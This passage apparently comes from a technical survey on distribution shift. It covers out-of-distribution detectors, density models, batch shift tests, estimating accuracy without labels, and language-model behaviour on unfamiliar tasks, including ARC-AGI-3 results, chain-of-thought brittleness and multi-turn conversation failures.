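*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) lists the "near" and "far" sets of unfamiliar pictures in OpenOOD, a standard benchmark. For a model trained on CIFAR-10, the near sets are CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which show other objects, and the far sets include handwritten digits, house numbers and textures. For a model trained on ImageNet, the near sets are SSB-hard and NINCO, and the far sets are iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O.

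Some recent detectors use CLIP to compare a picture with the names of the known classes and with a list of other words. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, give the usual score as

$$s(x) = \frac{\sum_c a(x,t_c)}{\sum_c a(x,t_c) + \sum_m a(x,\hat t_m)},$$

where $a(x,t)$ measures how well picture $x$ matches text $t$, the $t_c$ are the names of known classes and the $\hat t_m$ are the other words. The score is low if the picture matches the other words better. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports these OpenOOD results for a method of this type:

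| Known classes | Near set: miss rate, AUROC | Far set: miss rate, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | NINCO: 60.9%, 0.842 | Textures: 18.2%, 0.967 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10: 60.1%, 0.842 | Digits: 0.01%, 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100: 37.3%, 0.918 | Digits: 0.00%, 1.000 |

The method hardly ever mistakes a handwritten digit for a known object, but it misses most of the new classes in NINCO. Its AUROC there is 0.842, yet its miss rate is 61%, so the AUROC alone gives little idea of what a user would experience. CLIP's training pictures came from the web, so these classes are unfamiliar to it only in the sense that their names aren't among the allowed answers.

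Rozumnyi and colleagues built a harder test from ImageNet's validation set. They found 655 pictures that ImageNet assigns to one of its 1,000 classes but belong to none of them, such as a Denison barb (a kind of fish) labeled "electric ray". They combined eight classifiers trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet with 21 detectors. The best combination missed 64.4% of these pictures, and the best detector for ResNet-50 missed 80.2%.

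These pictures had already misled the people who labelled ImageNet, so they are at the hard end of the range. However, when unfamiliar pictures come from a different collection, a detector can succeed by responding to differences in photographic style. This test removes that shortcut because both kinds of picture went through the same collection process.

### Detectors fitted to unfamiliar pictures

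Developers use unfamiliar pictures to choose the settings for some detectors, then test those detectors on other pictures from the same dataset. Good results show that a detector hasn't memorized individual pictures, but it may have learned to recognize only that dataset.

Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, measured the difference by leaving whole datasets out. They fitted each detector once with pictures from the dataset on which they would test it, and once with pictures from all the other unfamiliar datasets. These are the average AUROCs for 11 ImageNet models and six CIFAR-100 architectures:

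| What the detector uses | ImageNet: same dataset, left out | CIFAR-100: same dataset, left out |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed formula with no fitting | 0.891, 0.891 | 0.808, 0.808 |
| 13 summary measures | 0.921, 0.902 | 0.852, 0.804 |
| All the features | 0.989, 0.917 | 0.945, 0.747 |

On CIFAR-100, fitting a linear detector to all the features appeared to raise the AUROC by almost 14 points, but on a dataset it had not been fitted to, the detector did worse than the unfitted formula. The number of parameters mattered much less than whether the detector's inputs revealed which class a picture resembled. Lee and Kang found no such inflation when developers chose a single constant on a separate validation dataset, as OpenOOD recommends, so that common practice seems sound.

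### Doubt between labels and distance in features

Li and colleagues' objection to epistemic uncertainty is part of a wider argument. Confidence and energy measure how unsure a classifier is about which known label to choose, while the Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual an input's features are. None of these scores is the probability that the input came from somewhere other than $P$, so detectors that use them flag some inputs from $P$ and miss some from elsewhere.

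Scores based on a classifier's uncertainty can fail to detect unfamiliar images, because a classifier can be uncertain about a familiar image, such as one showing two known objects, and confident about an unfamiliar one. When Li and colleagues compared ImageNet images to which several labels apply with images of new classes, these scores separated the two with an AUROC of only about 0.6. On images of striped textures, the same scores did about as well as guessing. Across 14 models and three sets of unfamiliar images, confidence had an average miss rate of 66.5%, and energy, entropy and the largest class score each averaged over 60%.

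Miss rates were even higher for a language model that decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It failed to detect as unfamiliar about 95% of the examples from SNLI, a dataset of sentences based on image captions. But SNLI uses the same three labels, so the model may well have answered many of these examples correctly. A high miss rate is clearly harmful only if the model gets the missed inputs wrong.

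The feature score fails most clearly in a small experiment by Li and colleagues, who trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks. The network was 95% accurate, but the Mahalanobis distance separated pictures of dogs from the familiar pictures with an AUROC of only 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. Telling a cat from a truck doesn't require any feature that distinguishes cats from dogs, and the network's features for cats and dogs largely overlapped.

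A model with three classes is an extreme case. To test how much information larger networks retain, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate ImageNet pictures from unfamiliar ones using the networks' features. A real detector could not be trained this way because the unfamiliar pictures would not be available in advance. Even so, for the largest network they tested, the AUROC on new classes was below 0.95. They call the remaining error irreducible, which is slightly too strong because a nonlinear classifier might extract more from the same features.

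A larger problem was finding the useful features. The team kept only the directions in which the familiar and unfamiliar features varied most, and chose how many to keep by testing on the unfamiliar pictures. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average, but directions chosen for one unfamiliar dataset made detection worse on others. This agrees with Lee and Kang's result. A network's features often contain enough information to detect a particular kind of unfamiliar picture, but the useful features differ from one kind to another, and the training data don't show which ones to use.

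### Training with outliers

Developers can also train the classifier itself to be unsure about unfamiliar inputs. In outlier exposure, they add a collection of outliers $D_{\text{out}}$ to the training data and minimize

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{out}}}\big[\ell(f(x'),u)\big],$$

where $u$ gives every class the same probability and $\alpha$ sets how much the outliers count. Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network this way, with pictures from Tiny ImageNet as outliers. It became better at detecting most of the new classes they tried, though not handwritten digits, which look nothing like the outliers.

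However, its accuracy fell by more than 10% on shifted pictures of the ten known classes, such as corrupted pictures and pictures from other collections. Its accuracy also fell on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures. A network trained to give low confidence to a broad range of unfamiliar pictures may also give low confidence to a blurred picture of a dog. This is a poor tradeoff for the clinic with the new scanner, because the model might otherwise have diagnosed the scanner's images correctly.

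A classifier with an extra "none of these" class can still miss unfamiliar inputs that resemble its known classes. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network put bottles and cans in the extra class but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which have more in common with the known classes.

### Density models

A seemingly more direct approach is to ignore the labels, train a generative model to estimate the density $p(x)$, and flag inputs where the density is low. The best-known evidence against this is the failure with house numbers described earlier, which Nalisnick and colleagues reported in 2019 and many researchers have since reproduced. In one recent replication, Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (*The Signal in the Noise*, 2026) used the density from a model trained on CIFAR-10 to detect house numbers and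 got an AUROC of 0.105, far worse than guessing. Reversing the score wouldn't solve the problem, because the same score from a model trained on house numbers detected CIFAR-10 pictures with an AUROC of 0.980.

Researchers disagree about why density-based detection fails. Nalisnick and colleagues pointed to the difference between density and probability in high dimensions, where the densest region may contain almost no samples. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) disputed this and attributed the failures to errors in the estimated density. Other researchers argue that a picture's low-level properties largely determine its density. In Bomatter and colleagues' experiments, simple pictures with plain backgrounds had the highest densities, which fits that explanation.

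Li and colleagues argue that even a perfect estimate of the density under $P$ would not be enough, because detection depends on the ratio between an input's density in the unfamiliar distribution and its density under $P$. Suppose familiar inputs are normally distributed around 0 and unfamiliar ones around 2, both with standard deviation 1. The points −2 and 2 have the same density under $P$, but 2 is about 7 times as dense among the unfamiliar inputs as among the familiar ones, while −2 is only about 1/400 as dense. They also deliberately made a density model of ImageNet features fit the data worse, and its detection of new classes steadily improved.

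Bomatter and colleagues offer a partial solution. They use a generative model that converts a picture into noise by a reversible process. If the picture is familiar, its noise should look like thousands of independent draws from a standard normal distribution, so a single picture provides a large sample. The method tests whether the values have the right distribution and whether they are correlated, then flags the picture if either result is unusual. Setting the threshold for a chosen false-alarm rate requires only familiar pictures.

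| Training pictures | Unfamiliar pictures | AUROC from density | AUROC from noise tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.105 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 | Faces | 0.496 | 0.671 |
| Faces | House numbers | 0.179 | 0.986 |
| Faces | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.910 |

The repair works very well on house numbers, but much less well on faces for the model trained on CIFAR-10. The tests also flag some familiar pictures with large plain backgrounds, because the model doesn't turn these areas into proper noise. Bomatter and colleagues give a reason to distrust very high scores for telling faces from CIFAR-10 pictures. An earlier method's AUROC fell from 0.999 to 0.502 when its developers shrank the faces to CIFAR-10 size instead of enlarging the CIFAR-10 pictures. The method had apparently been detecting the blur from enlargement.

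### Limits on any detector

Some of these difficulties apply to every possible method. Fang and colleagues (2022) studied whether OOD detection is learnable, meaning that a method gets reliably close to the best possible error rate with enough training data. Jaziri and colleagues summarize this and related work as showing that detection isn't learnable in general without restrictions on the detectors or on how familiar and unfamiliar inputs are related.

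In the one-dimensional example, if familiar and unfamiliar inputs are equally common, the best rule flags everything above 1 and has an error rate of 16%. If the unfamiliar inputs were centred on −2 instead, the best rule would flag everything below −1. The training data are the same in both cases, so no detector trained on them can be the best in both. A compromise that flags both tails has an error rate of at least 22%. Detection can still work, but any guarantee has to assume something about which unfamiliar inputs will appear.

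Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues (2023), in *Expecting The Unexpected*, show how much depends on that assumption in practice. They tested detectors for ImageNet models on five kinds of unusual picture. These are the AUROCs for a Vision Transformer:

| Score | New classes | Adversarial | Computer-generated | Corrupted | Two known objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
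| Energy | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Mahalanobis, all layers | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.26 |
| Combination | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.73 |

The method in the last row combines several scores by modelling how they vary together on familiar pictures. It does best of the four on computer-generated pictures and on pictures of two known objects, and comes within 0.03 of the best on the other kinds. It never does as badly as the Mahalanobis distance does on pictures of two known objects. A team that can't say what kind of unfamiliar input to expect would probably do better with such a combination than with the score that does best on a benchmark of new classes.

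Jaziri and colleagues also collect several measurements at different stages of a process that removes noise from an image. They aim to identify the kind of shift as well as detect it, because the appropriate response may be to clean the image, discard it or retrain the model, depending on the kind. With ordinary detectors trained on CIFAR-10, each kind of unfamiliar image was easy to distinguish from familiar images, but the scores for different kinds overlapped heavily.

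### The case for detection

A detector with a high miss rate can still be useful. Suppose a clinic handles 1,000 images a week, and 10 show a disease the model wasn't trained to recognize. If the detector passes 95% of familiar images and misses 61% of the unfamiliar ones, it flags about 53 images a week, of which about 4 show the new disease. A specialist who checked 53 random images a week would find about one such case every two weeks. Checking the flagged images instead finds about seven times as many cases, but about six of the ten patients still get a wrong answer with no warning.

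Detecting unfamiliar inputs doesn't have to lower accuracy. A score computed from an existing classifier doesn't change the classifier's answers, unlike outlier exposure, which can change them because it trains the classifier further. When an input belongs to a class that wasn't in the training data, any label the classifier gives is wrong, so withholding the answer is the only good outcome.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes where a detector fits in safety engineering. Engineers define an operational design domain, the set of conditions for which they claim a system is safe. They then write a safety case, a documented argument with evidence that the system meets its safety requirements within that domain. The argument no longer applies once the system leaves the domain, so a detector has to monitor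 whether it has left. The safety case also needs a plan for responding to the detector's alerts.

Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vehicle built to read European traffic signs. A Chinese sign is outside its domain. A rare European sign is inside the domain but may have too few training examples. The model may also have failed to learn a sign that the training data covered adequately. Hodge and colleagues treat all three as problems for OOD detection, but a score of unfamiliarity shouldn't be expected to flag the last sign, which is familiar. An ordinary test on held-out pictures of that sign would reveal the problem. So a detector can supply evidence for a safety case, but it can't replace validation within the domain, and the safety case has to account for the detector's miss rate.

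### Testing a batch

A team can check whether a population has shifted by using a two-sample test, which measures the difference between a sample of old inputs and a sample of new ones, then calculates how often a difference at least that large would arise by chance if both came from $P$. A common choice for a single numeric variable is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. It compares the shares of old and new cases at or below each possible value, and uses the largest gap as the measure of difference. With 1,000 cases in each sample, a gap of more than about 6.1 percentage points would occur by chance less than 5% of the time.

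An image contains thousands of numbers, so a team first has to reduce it to a few. In *Failing Loudly* (2019), Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton compared ways to do this and got the best results from the outputs of an already trained classifier. They tested each output separately and used a stricter threshold to allow for the number of tests.

Even the share of patients a model flags can reveal a shift. In the earlier example of label shift, the retinopathy model flagged 13.5% of patients at the hospital and 22% at the clinic. With 100 patients at the clinic, that difference is 2.5 standard errors, which is fairly strong evidence of a shift, but with 25 patients it is only 1.2 standard errors.

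Batch tests are weak at detecting a few unfamiliar inputs. If 1% of images come from a new scanner, the true gap in the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is at most one percentage point. The team would need about 37,000 images in each sample before a gap of that size reached the threshold. With a million images in each sample, however, even a gap of 0.2 points is statistically significant, though it may not affect accuracy. A significant result therefore indicates that $Q$ differs from $P$, but not whether the difference is harmful.

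Reducing images to a single score can also hide a shift completely. Extending work by Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, Jaziri and colleagues prove that for almost any score, there are different populations with the same distribution of scores. Suppose half the hospital's photographs at every level of confidence come from men. A clinic that treats only women would produce the same distribution of confidences as the hospital, and a test based on confidence would raise an alarm no more often than if nothing had changed. The populations in their proof are new mixtures of familiar inputs, so the theorem applies more to monitoring populations than to detecting single OOD inputs.

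### Estimating accuracy without labels

A clinic would rather know the model's new accuracy than whether the population has changed. One approach uses the average confidence on the new inputs as the estimate, which works only if the model stays calibrated. In 2022, Garg and colleagues proposed an alternative called average thresholded confidence. It uses labelled held-out cases to find a threshold $t$ for which the share of cases above it equals the model's accuracy $a_P$:

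$$\Pr_P[s(x) \ge t] = a_P.$$

The estimate for the new population is then the share of its cases above the same threshold:

$$\hat a_Q = \Pr_Q[s(x)\ge t].$$

In the cataract example, the model is 95% accurate on clear photographs and 70% accurate on those of cataract patients, or 92.5% overall at the hospital. If 95% of the clear photographs and 70% of the cataract photographs are above the threshold, the method correctly forecasts 82.5% for the clinic with the equal mix. But if the shares are 93% and 88%, they still average 92.5% at the hospital, and the forecast for the clinic is 90.5%, eight points too high. The overall average at the hospital is the same in both cases, but a check within each group could tell them apart.

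The accuracy forecast can be much worse for unfamiliar inputs. In Hein and colleagues' experiment, 95% of CIFAR-10 pictures had confidence above a certain threshold, and so did 78.3% of house numbers. For a network with 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the method would use that threshold and forecast about 78% accuracy on the house numbers, even though every answer on them is wrong.

Garg and colleagues prove that estimating a model's accuracy on a new population is in general as hard as finding the best possible model for that population, so every estimation method depends on assumptions about the shift. The simplest reason is concept shift. The new guideline in the earlier example can lower the model's accuracy by nine points while the model's outputs keep the same distribution as at the hospital. No method that uses only the inputs can detect this drop. The accuracy forecast stays at 92.5%, and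 a two-sample test on the photographs raises an alarm only at its false-alarm rate.

### Accepting or abstaining under shift

Many systems accept an answer only if its score is above a threshold and otherwise abstain, perhaps by passing the case to a person. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right, and coverage is the share of cases the system accepts. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, studied how to certify from labelled examples that precision is above a target, such as 90%, and what happens to that certificate under shift.

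In one of their tests, a language model sorted requests by the user's intention, but some requests were out of scope, meaning they fit none of the known intentions. Out-of-scope requests made up 6.25% of the data used to set the threshold. When their share rose to 30%, the precision of the unchanged rule fell to 0.753, so about one in four accepted answers was wrong.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the rule accepts 90% of in-scope requests, with 97% of those answers right, and mistakenly accepts 60% of out-of-scope requests. If the share of out-of-scope requests rises from 6.25% to 30%, the rule's precision falls from 93% to 75%, even though its acceptance rates and the accuracy of accepted in-scope answers stay the same.

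Reweighting could help because the labelled data already included out-of-scope requests. Reweighting with the true proportions raised precision to 0.935 but lowered coverage to 0.455. With estimated proportions, precision was 0.867, below the target, and coverage was 0.687.

Priye and colleagues also turned some of the model's confident, correct answers into errors while leaving the requests unchanged. Reweighting by the inputs can't correct for this, because every density ratio is 1. At 5% severity, new labels brought precision back to 0.913, with coverage of 0.517. At 10%, the procedure could not certify any threshold and abstained on everything.

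Collecting new labels also takes a lot of work when the error rate is close to the limit. If the true error rate is 5%, a team needs 179 labeled accepted examples to have an 80% chance of certifying 90% precision for a single group. To certify fifty groups at once, it needs 450 per group at the same error rate, and 13,407 per group if the true error rate is 9%.

Waiting for an alarm before collecting those labels is also risky, because the alarm may come late or not at all. Priye and colleagues ran a monitor that labelled 5% of the traffic. When the answers had changed with a severity of 2.5%, the monitor detected the change within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time, and by then users had already received the answers that the rule had accepted.

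## Language models trained on very broad data

Reweighting, batch tests and similarity scores all need a sample of the training data for comparison. Users of large language models rarely have one, because most developers don't publish the training text, which covers much of the web. If a model gives a wrong answer about a tax rule, the user usually can't find out whether its training data contained a thousand pages on the rule or none.

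Even with access to the training data, it would be hard to say which requests fall inside its support. There are 81 trillion ordered pairs of seven-digit numbers, so a request to add two of them probably appears nowhere in the data, even though it is ordinary addition. Whether such a request is inside the support depends, as in the earlier disputes, on what counts as the same kind of input.

Language models have two training distributions, the broad text used in pretraining and the much smaller set of example requests and responses used in fine-tuning. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) describe a different failure for inputs outside each distribution. Requests unlike the fine-tuning examples tend to produce nonsense. Requests that resemble those examples but need knowledge the pretrained model lacks tend to produce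 plausible false answers, which are harder to notice.

### Three ways to judge familiarity

Researchers who can't inspect the training data can still estimate how often a fact or a type of task occurs in a public collection of web text, then check whether errors increase as examples become scarcer. Kang and colleagues cite work that found that language models invent facts more often about things rarely mentioned in their training data. But a count of exact phrases misses paraphrases and translations, and, as the seven-digit sums show, a request with a count of zero isn't necessarily unfamiliar. Rare facts may also be harder for other reasons, such as sources that contradict each other.

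Dates offer a sharper test, because text from before a model's training cutoff can't contain reports of a later event, which rules out a memorized answer. However, a new exam paper from a familiar board is only a fresh sample of a familiar kind of question. A question about who runs the finance ministry may have familiar wording but a new correct answer, which is concept shift. A drop in accuracy after the cutoff can therefore have any of the causes distinguished in the earlier sections.

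Researchers can be certain that an input lies outside the support of the training distribution only if they train a model from scratch on known data. They can then add or remove one kind of example and measure the effect. Most have the resources to do this only with small models and simple data, and they can't learn from the results what a commercial model's training data contained.

### Reasoning about strings of letters

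Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, used controlled training to study chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. They trained models with between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters to manipulate short strings of letters. One operation replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, which turns APPLE into NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, which gives PPLEA. In a typical problem, the model has to apply two operations in a row, writing the intermediate string and then the final one.

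The models got every problem completely right when the combination of operations had occurred in training. They got 0.01% right when both operations were familiar but the combination was new, and none when at least one operation was new. In one test, the training data included three of the four possible ordered pairs of operations, omitting only the one that moves the first letter twice. The models wrote the intermediate step correctly every time but almost always gave the wrong answer.

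In another test, models trained on the two operations in one order had to apply them in the reverse order. They always got the intermediate step wrong but the answer right, because the two operations give the same result in either order. In both tests, the written reasoning was a poor guide to the answer's reliability.

Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters, often because they added or dropped letters to make four. Inserting, deleting or replacing parts of the problem caused errors too. These changes did the most damage when they affected the letters or the names of the operations, which determine the answer.

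Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is "a brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. They support this with a bound, which in the notation used so far is

$$R_Q(f) \le \hat R(f) + 2B\,\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) + B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Here $B$ is the largest possible loss, and the total variation distance $\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to any set of cases. That distance is 1 whenever none of the test problems could occur in training, which was true of all the new combinations. The bound then exceeds the largest possible loss, so, like the Ben-David bound on flexible models, it permits failure without predicting it. (The last term is Hoeffding's margin, so $\hat R(f)$ should come from held-out examples, although the theorem uses the training loss.)

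The experiments are better evidence than the theorem. They show that a network can fit its training distribution perfectly and still fail on a problem that most people would consider nearly identical. It is much less clear whether a large commercial model would fail in the same way, because web text contains far more variety than the experiments' training data. Training on three combinations of two operations does little to make a network learn a general rule for combining operations, just as three training hospitals gave little evidence of how hospitals differ.

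Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on data in which about 15 in every 100,000 examples were of the missing kind, and it quickly learned to solve such problems. They take this as support for their view that success depends on similar examples in training. It also means that a broad training set needs only a very small share of examples of a task for the failure to disappear.

Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned two larger models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B, on the letter problems, which neither model could do beforehand, and found similar patterns. But fine-tuning on a narrow set of puzzles may make a model apply that set's pattern to every problem, so this is weak evidence about how the models reason in ordinary use. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that letter strings lack much of the richness of language, and that they can't run a precise test on commercial models because the training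 data are hidden.

### The ARC-AGI-3 games

If models could reason only about things close to their training data, their scores on deliberately unfamiliar tasks should stay low. *ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of such tasks, in which an agent has to explore abstract, turn-based games and work out the goal. The agent sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and a list of legal actions, but gets no instructions. People with no prior knowledge solved all 135 games, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

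The score for each level is the square of the number of actions a person needs divided by the number the model needs, with a maximum of 1. If a person needs 10 actions and a model needs 100, the model earns 1% for that level. These are the best results on unpublished games with ARC Prize's standard test setup:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Best at launch | 0.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
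| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

The first two figures come from Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, the third from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, and the fourth from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The human baseline may have become easier to match in the meantime. The Decoder described it in March as the second-best of ten first-time players, while ARC Prize refers in September to the median player who completed the level. But even if the median player needs twice as many actions as the second-best, the change could at most quadruple a score, from 0.5% to 2%.

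A low score on this benchmark in March was therefore a poor guide to what models could do six months later. It was also a poor measure of how well they handled new rules, because the result depended heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. ARC Prize's standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. A second harness, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long histories. Astra scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, and still scored 96.7% with its reasoning effort set to "none", compared with 62.7% at maximum effort in the standard harness.

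Astra apparently had more trouble keeping track of a long game than working out unfamiliar rules. Scores from different harnesses also can't be compared directly. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a widely repeated comparison, Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, used scores from different harnesses.

Earlier models may have had the same handicap. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a harness that retains Sol's reasoning and compresses old context. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 38.3% with these settings, compared with the official 7.8%. Those two figures may come from different games, since 38.3% is closer to triple the 13.3% that Sol scored on the published games. Zeng and colleagues report about 99% on the published games, using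 two models older than Opus 5 and a harness that makes them write each game's rules as a program. Zeng's team reran low-scoring games with the second model and kept the better score, and ARC Prize has not verified the result.

### Whether the games stayed new

ARC Prize doesn't publish the games it uses for official scores, but anyone can study the published ones and practise on similar games. Opus 5 was the first leading model developed after the format was released. The Decoder notes that this may have let Anthropic train it on the skills involved, but says there is no evidence that it trained on the actual games. ARC Prize attributes the gain to better reasoning.

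Results on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, give some reason for doubt. Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by much less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. In a game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. In another game, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Guanghan Ning, who made Witness, says this pattern is consistent with Opus 5 having been trained on games of the same genre, although his test can't identify what training data Anthropic used.

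Other results show how much familiarity with a game can raise a model's score. The Decoder describes a test in which Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with a harness built by hand for it, and 0% on an unfamiliar game. Agno, a software vendor, reports that Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 37 without help and 96 with another model's notes on the games. One prize-winning entrant in the contest described by ARC Prize (2026) also found that scores on published games didn't reliably predict leaderboard scores.

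The unpublished games were probably new to Astra, but games of that type may not have been. If so, as with CLIP and picture styles, its success may be little evidence of how it would do on the next unfamiliar type. ARC Prize similarly notes that its results are limited in scope, because its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the world. Even so, the record is strong evidence against treating a failure on new tasks as permanent in language models.

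### Answers to unfamiliar questions

Solving new games doesn't show whether a model becomes less confident when it doesn't know enough to answer a question. Kang and a different team had already found that ordinary networks drift towards a constant answer on unfamiliar inputs. Kang and colleagues then proposed that, in a fine-tuned language model, this constant answer comes from the fine-tuning examples that the pretrained model didn't know enough to answer.

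Their explanation is that fine-tuning can easily connect a familiar question with its correct answer, because the model learned most of what it needs during pretraining. For an unfamiliar question, the model can reduce its loss more easily by learning what such answers tend to look like. Its default for unfamiliar questions is therefore the constant answer described earlier, computed from the unfamiliar examples alone.

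To test this, they needed a measure of familiarity that didn't require the pretraining data. They showed the pretrained model a few sample questions with answers, then the test question, and recorded how badly it did. For trivia questions, the score was the number of wrong answers in 12 attempts. This measures what the model can do rather than what it saw in training, so a difficult question on a familiar subject can count as unfamiliar.

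In one experiment, two copies of Llama 2 7B were fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions. For both, the correct answers to familiar questions were evenly spread over A, B, C and D. The correct answers to unfamiliar questions were also evenly spread for the first model, but were half B and half C for the second. As test questions became less familiar, each model's predictions approached the distribution of answers it had been trained on for unfamiliar questions. The training data differed only in the unfamiliar examples, so this is good evidence that those examples set a model's default predictions for unfamiliar questions.

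The same approach can teach a model to abstain. When Kang and colleagues changed the training targets for unfamiliar trivia questions to "I don't know", the model gave that response more often as questions became less familiar. A model trained with the same number of "I don't know" targets, but not matched to unfamiliar questions, abstained at about the same rate on familiar and unfamiliar ones.

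Rewards had a similar effect in reinforcement learning. A correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3, so a random guess among four options averaged −1.75 points (0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3). The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also lost 3 points, which made guessing the better choice, but abstained when abstaining scored zero. With abstaining scored at zero, an ideal model would answer only when its chance of being right was above 60%.

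For longer texts such as biographies, a separate reward model usually scores factual accuracy, and it can also be wrong about unfamiliar subjects. Kang and colleagues found that scores that were too high did more harm than scores that were too low. Training the reward model to avoid overestimates made the texts more accurate.

Developers can build on this result, but Llama 2 7B is a small model from 2023. The labels also have to match what the particular model knows, because a larger model may be able to answer questions that a smaller one can't, and labels made for the smaller model would teach it to withhold those answers. A model that says "I don't know" at the right times may still be badly calibrated when it claims to be 80% sure. A shift can also make a score threshold unreliable, as in the earlier test of sorting requests by intention.

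People also judge confidence from wording. Mukundan and colleagues give the example of a clinical summary that turns a "possible drug reaction" into a "drug allergy". The summary is fluent, but the patient's record no longer shows that the finding was uncertain.

### Requests spread over a conversation

Most benchmarks give a model everything it needs in a single message, but people often start with a vague request and add details later. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) measured the effect of this difference by splitting 600 benchmark instructions into pieces. One was a word problem about how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs. In the split version, the user first asks only how long until the boy is ready, then reveals in later messages how many he makes per hour, how many he needs and how fast they melt.

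A second language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per message. As a control, Laban and Hayashi also put all the pieces into one message as a list. They tested 15 models ten times on each instruction in each format, for a total of more than 200,000 conversations. These are the scores out of 100 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models they tested:

| Task | Original request | All pieces at once | One piece at a time |
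|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 97.4 | 95.7 | 68.1 |
| Database queries | 97.3 | 94.9 | 43.8 |
| Commands to software tools | 97.8 | 98.1 | 36.3 |
| Arithmetic problems | 90.2 | 89.3 | 64.3 |
| Captions for tables | 54.8 | 56.9 | 46.2 |
| Summaries with sources | 31.2 | 31.8 | 24.9 |

Across all models and tasks, spreading a request over a conversation lowered scores by an average of 39% of their original value. When the models received the pieces of the request together in one list, they kept about 95% of the original score, so rewording explains little of the loss. For most tasks, the models had several chances to answer, because the simulation ended as soon as any attempt was correct.

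The loss came mainly from lower reliability. For each instruction, Laban and Hayashi compared the 90th percentile of a model's scores (its best runs) with the 10th (its worst). The best runs were only 16% worse in conversation, but the gap between best and worst more than doubled, to about 50 points. The models could usually still do the task, but they often failed on individual runs. Reducing the randomness in their output improved reliability much less in conversation than it did with complete requests.

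The models tended to attempt a full answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions and keep relying on those assumptions after the user had supplied the facts. A conversation differs from the shifts caused by a new scanner or a change in patients because the model's own earlier mistakes become part of its next input. Two models with the same users may therefore soon face different inputs.

Repeating all the user's earlier details at every turn raised GPT-4o's average on four tasks from 59.1 to 65.3, still far below its 93.0 on complete requests. A single recap at the end raised it to 76.6, but in real use nobody knows in advance which message will be the last. Users are therefore better off starting again with one complete request.

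Laban and Hayashi acknowledge that the conversations were artificial. Real users don't usually divide a request into the smallest possible pieces, although in a smaller experiment even two messages were enough to cause the problem. Real users may also leave out essential facts altogether, which the simulated users never did, so Laban and Hayashi think they probably underestimated the loss.

The models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, so its percentages shouldn't be applied to current models. Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, whose games reveal information over many moves, suggests that newer models can handle some long interactions if their harness preserves their reasoning. But the games don't include a user who leaves out information.

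A study with real people found a similar gap between tests and use. Mukundan and colleagues report that Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 participants ten medical scenarios. The language models did well on their own, but people who used them identified the relevant conditions less accurately than a control group using its usual resources. The groups didn't differ significantly in their choice of what to do next. Some participants gave incomplete information, some didn't follow good recommendations, and the models misinterpreted some of their input.

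### Whether open-ended conversation has a testable distribution

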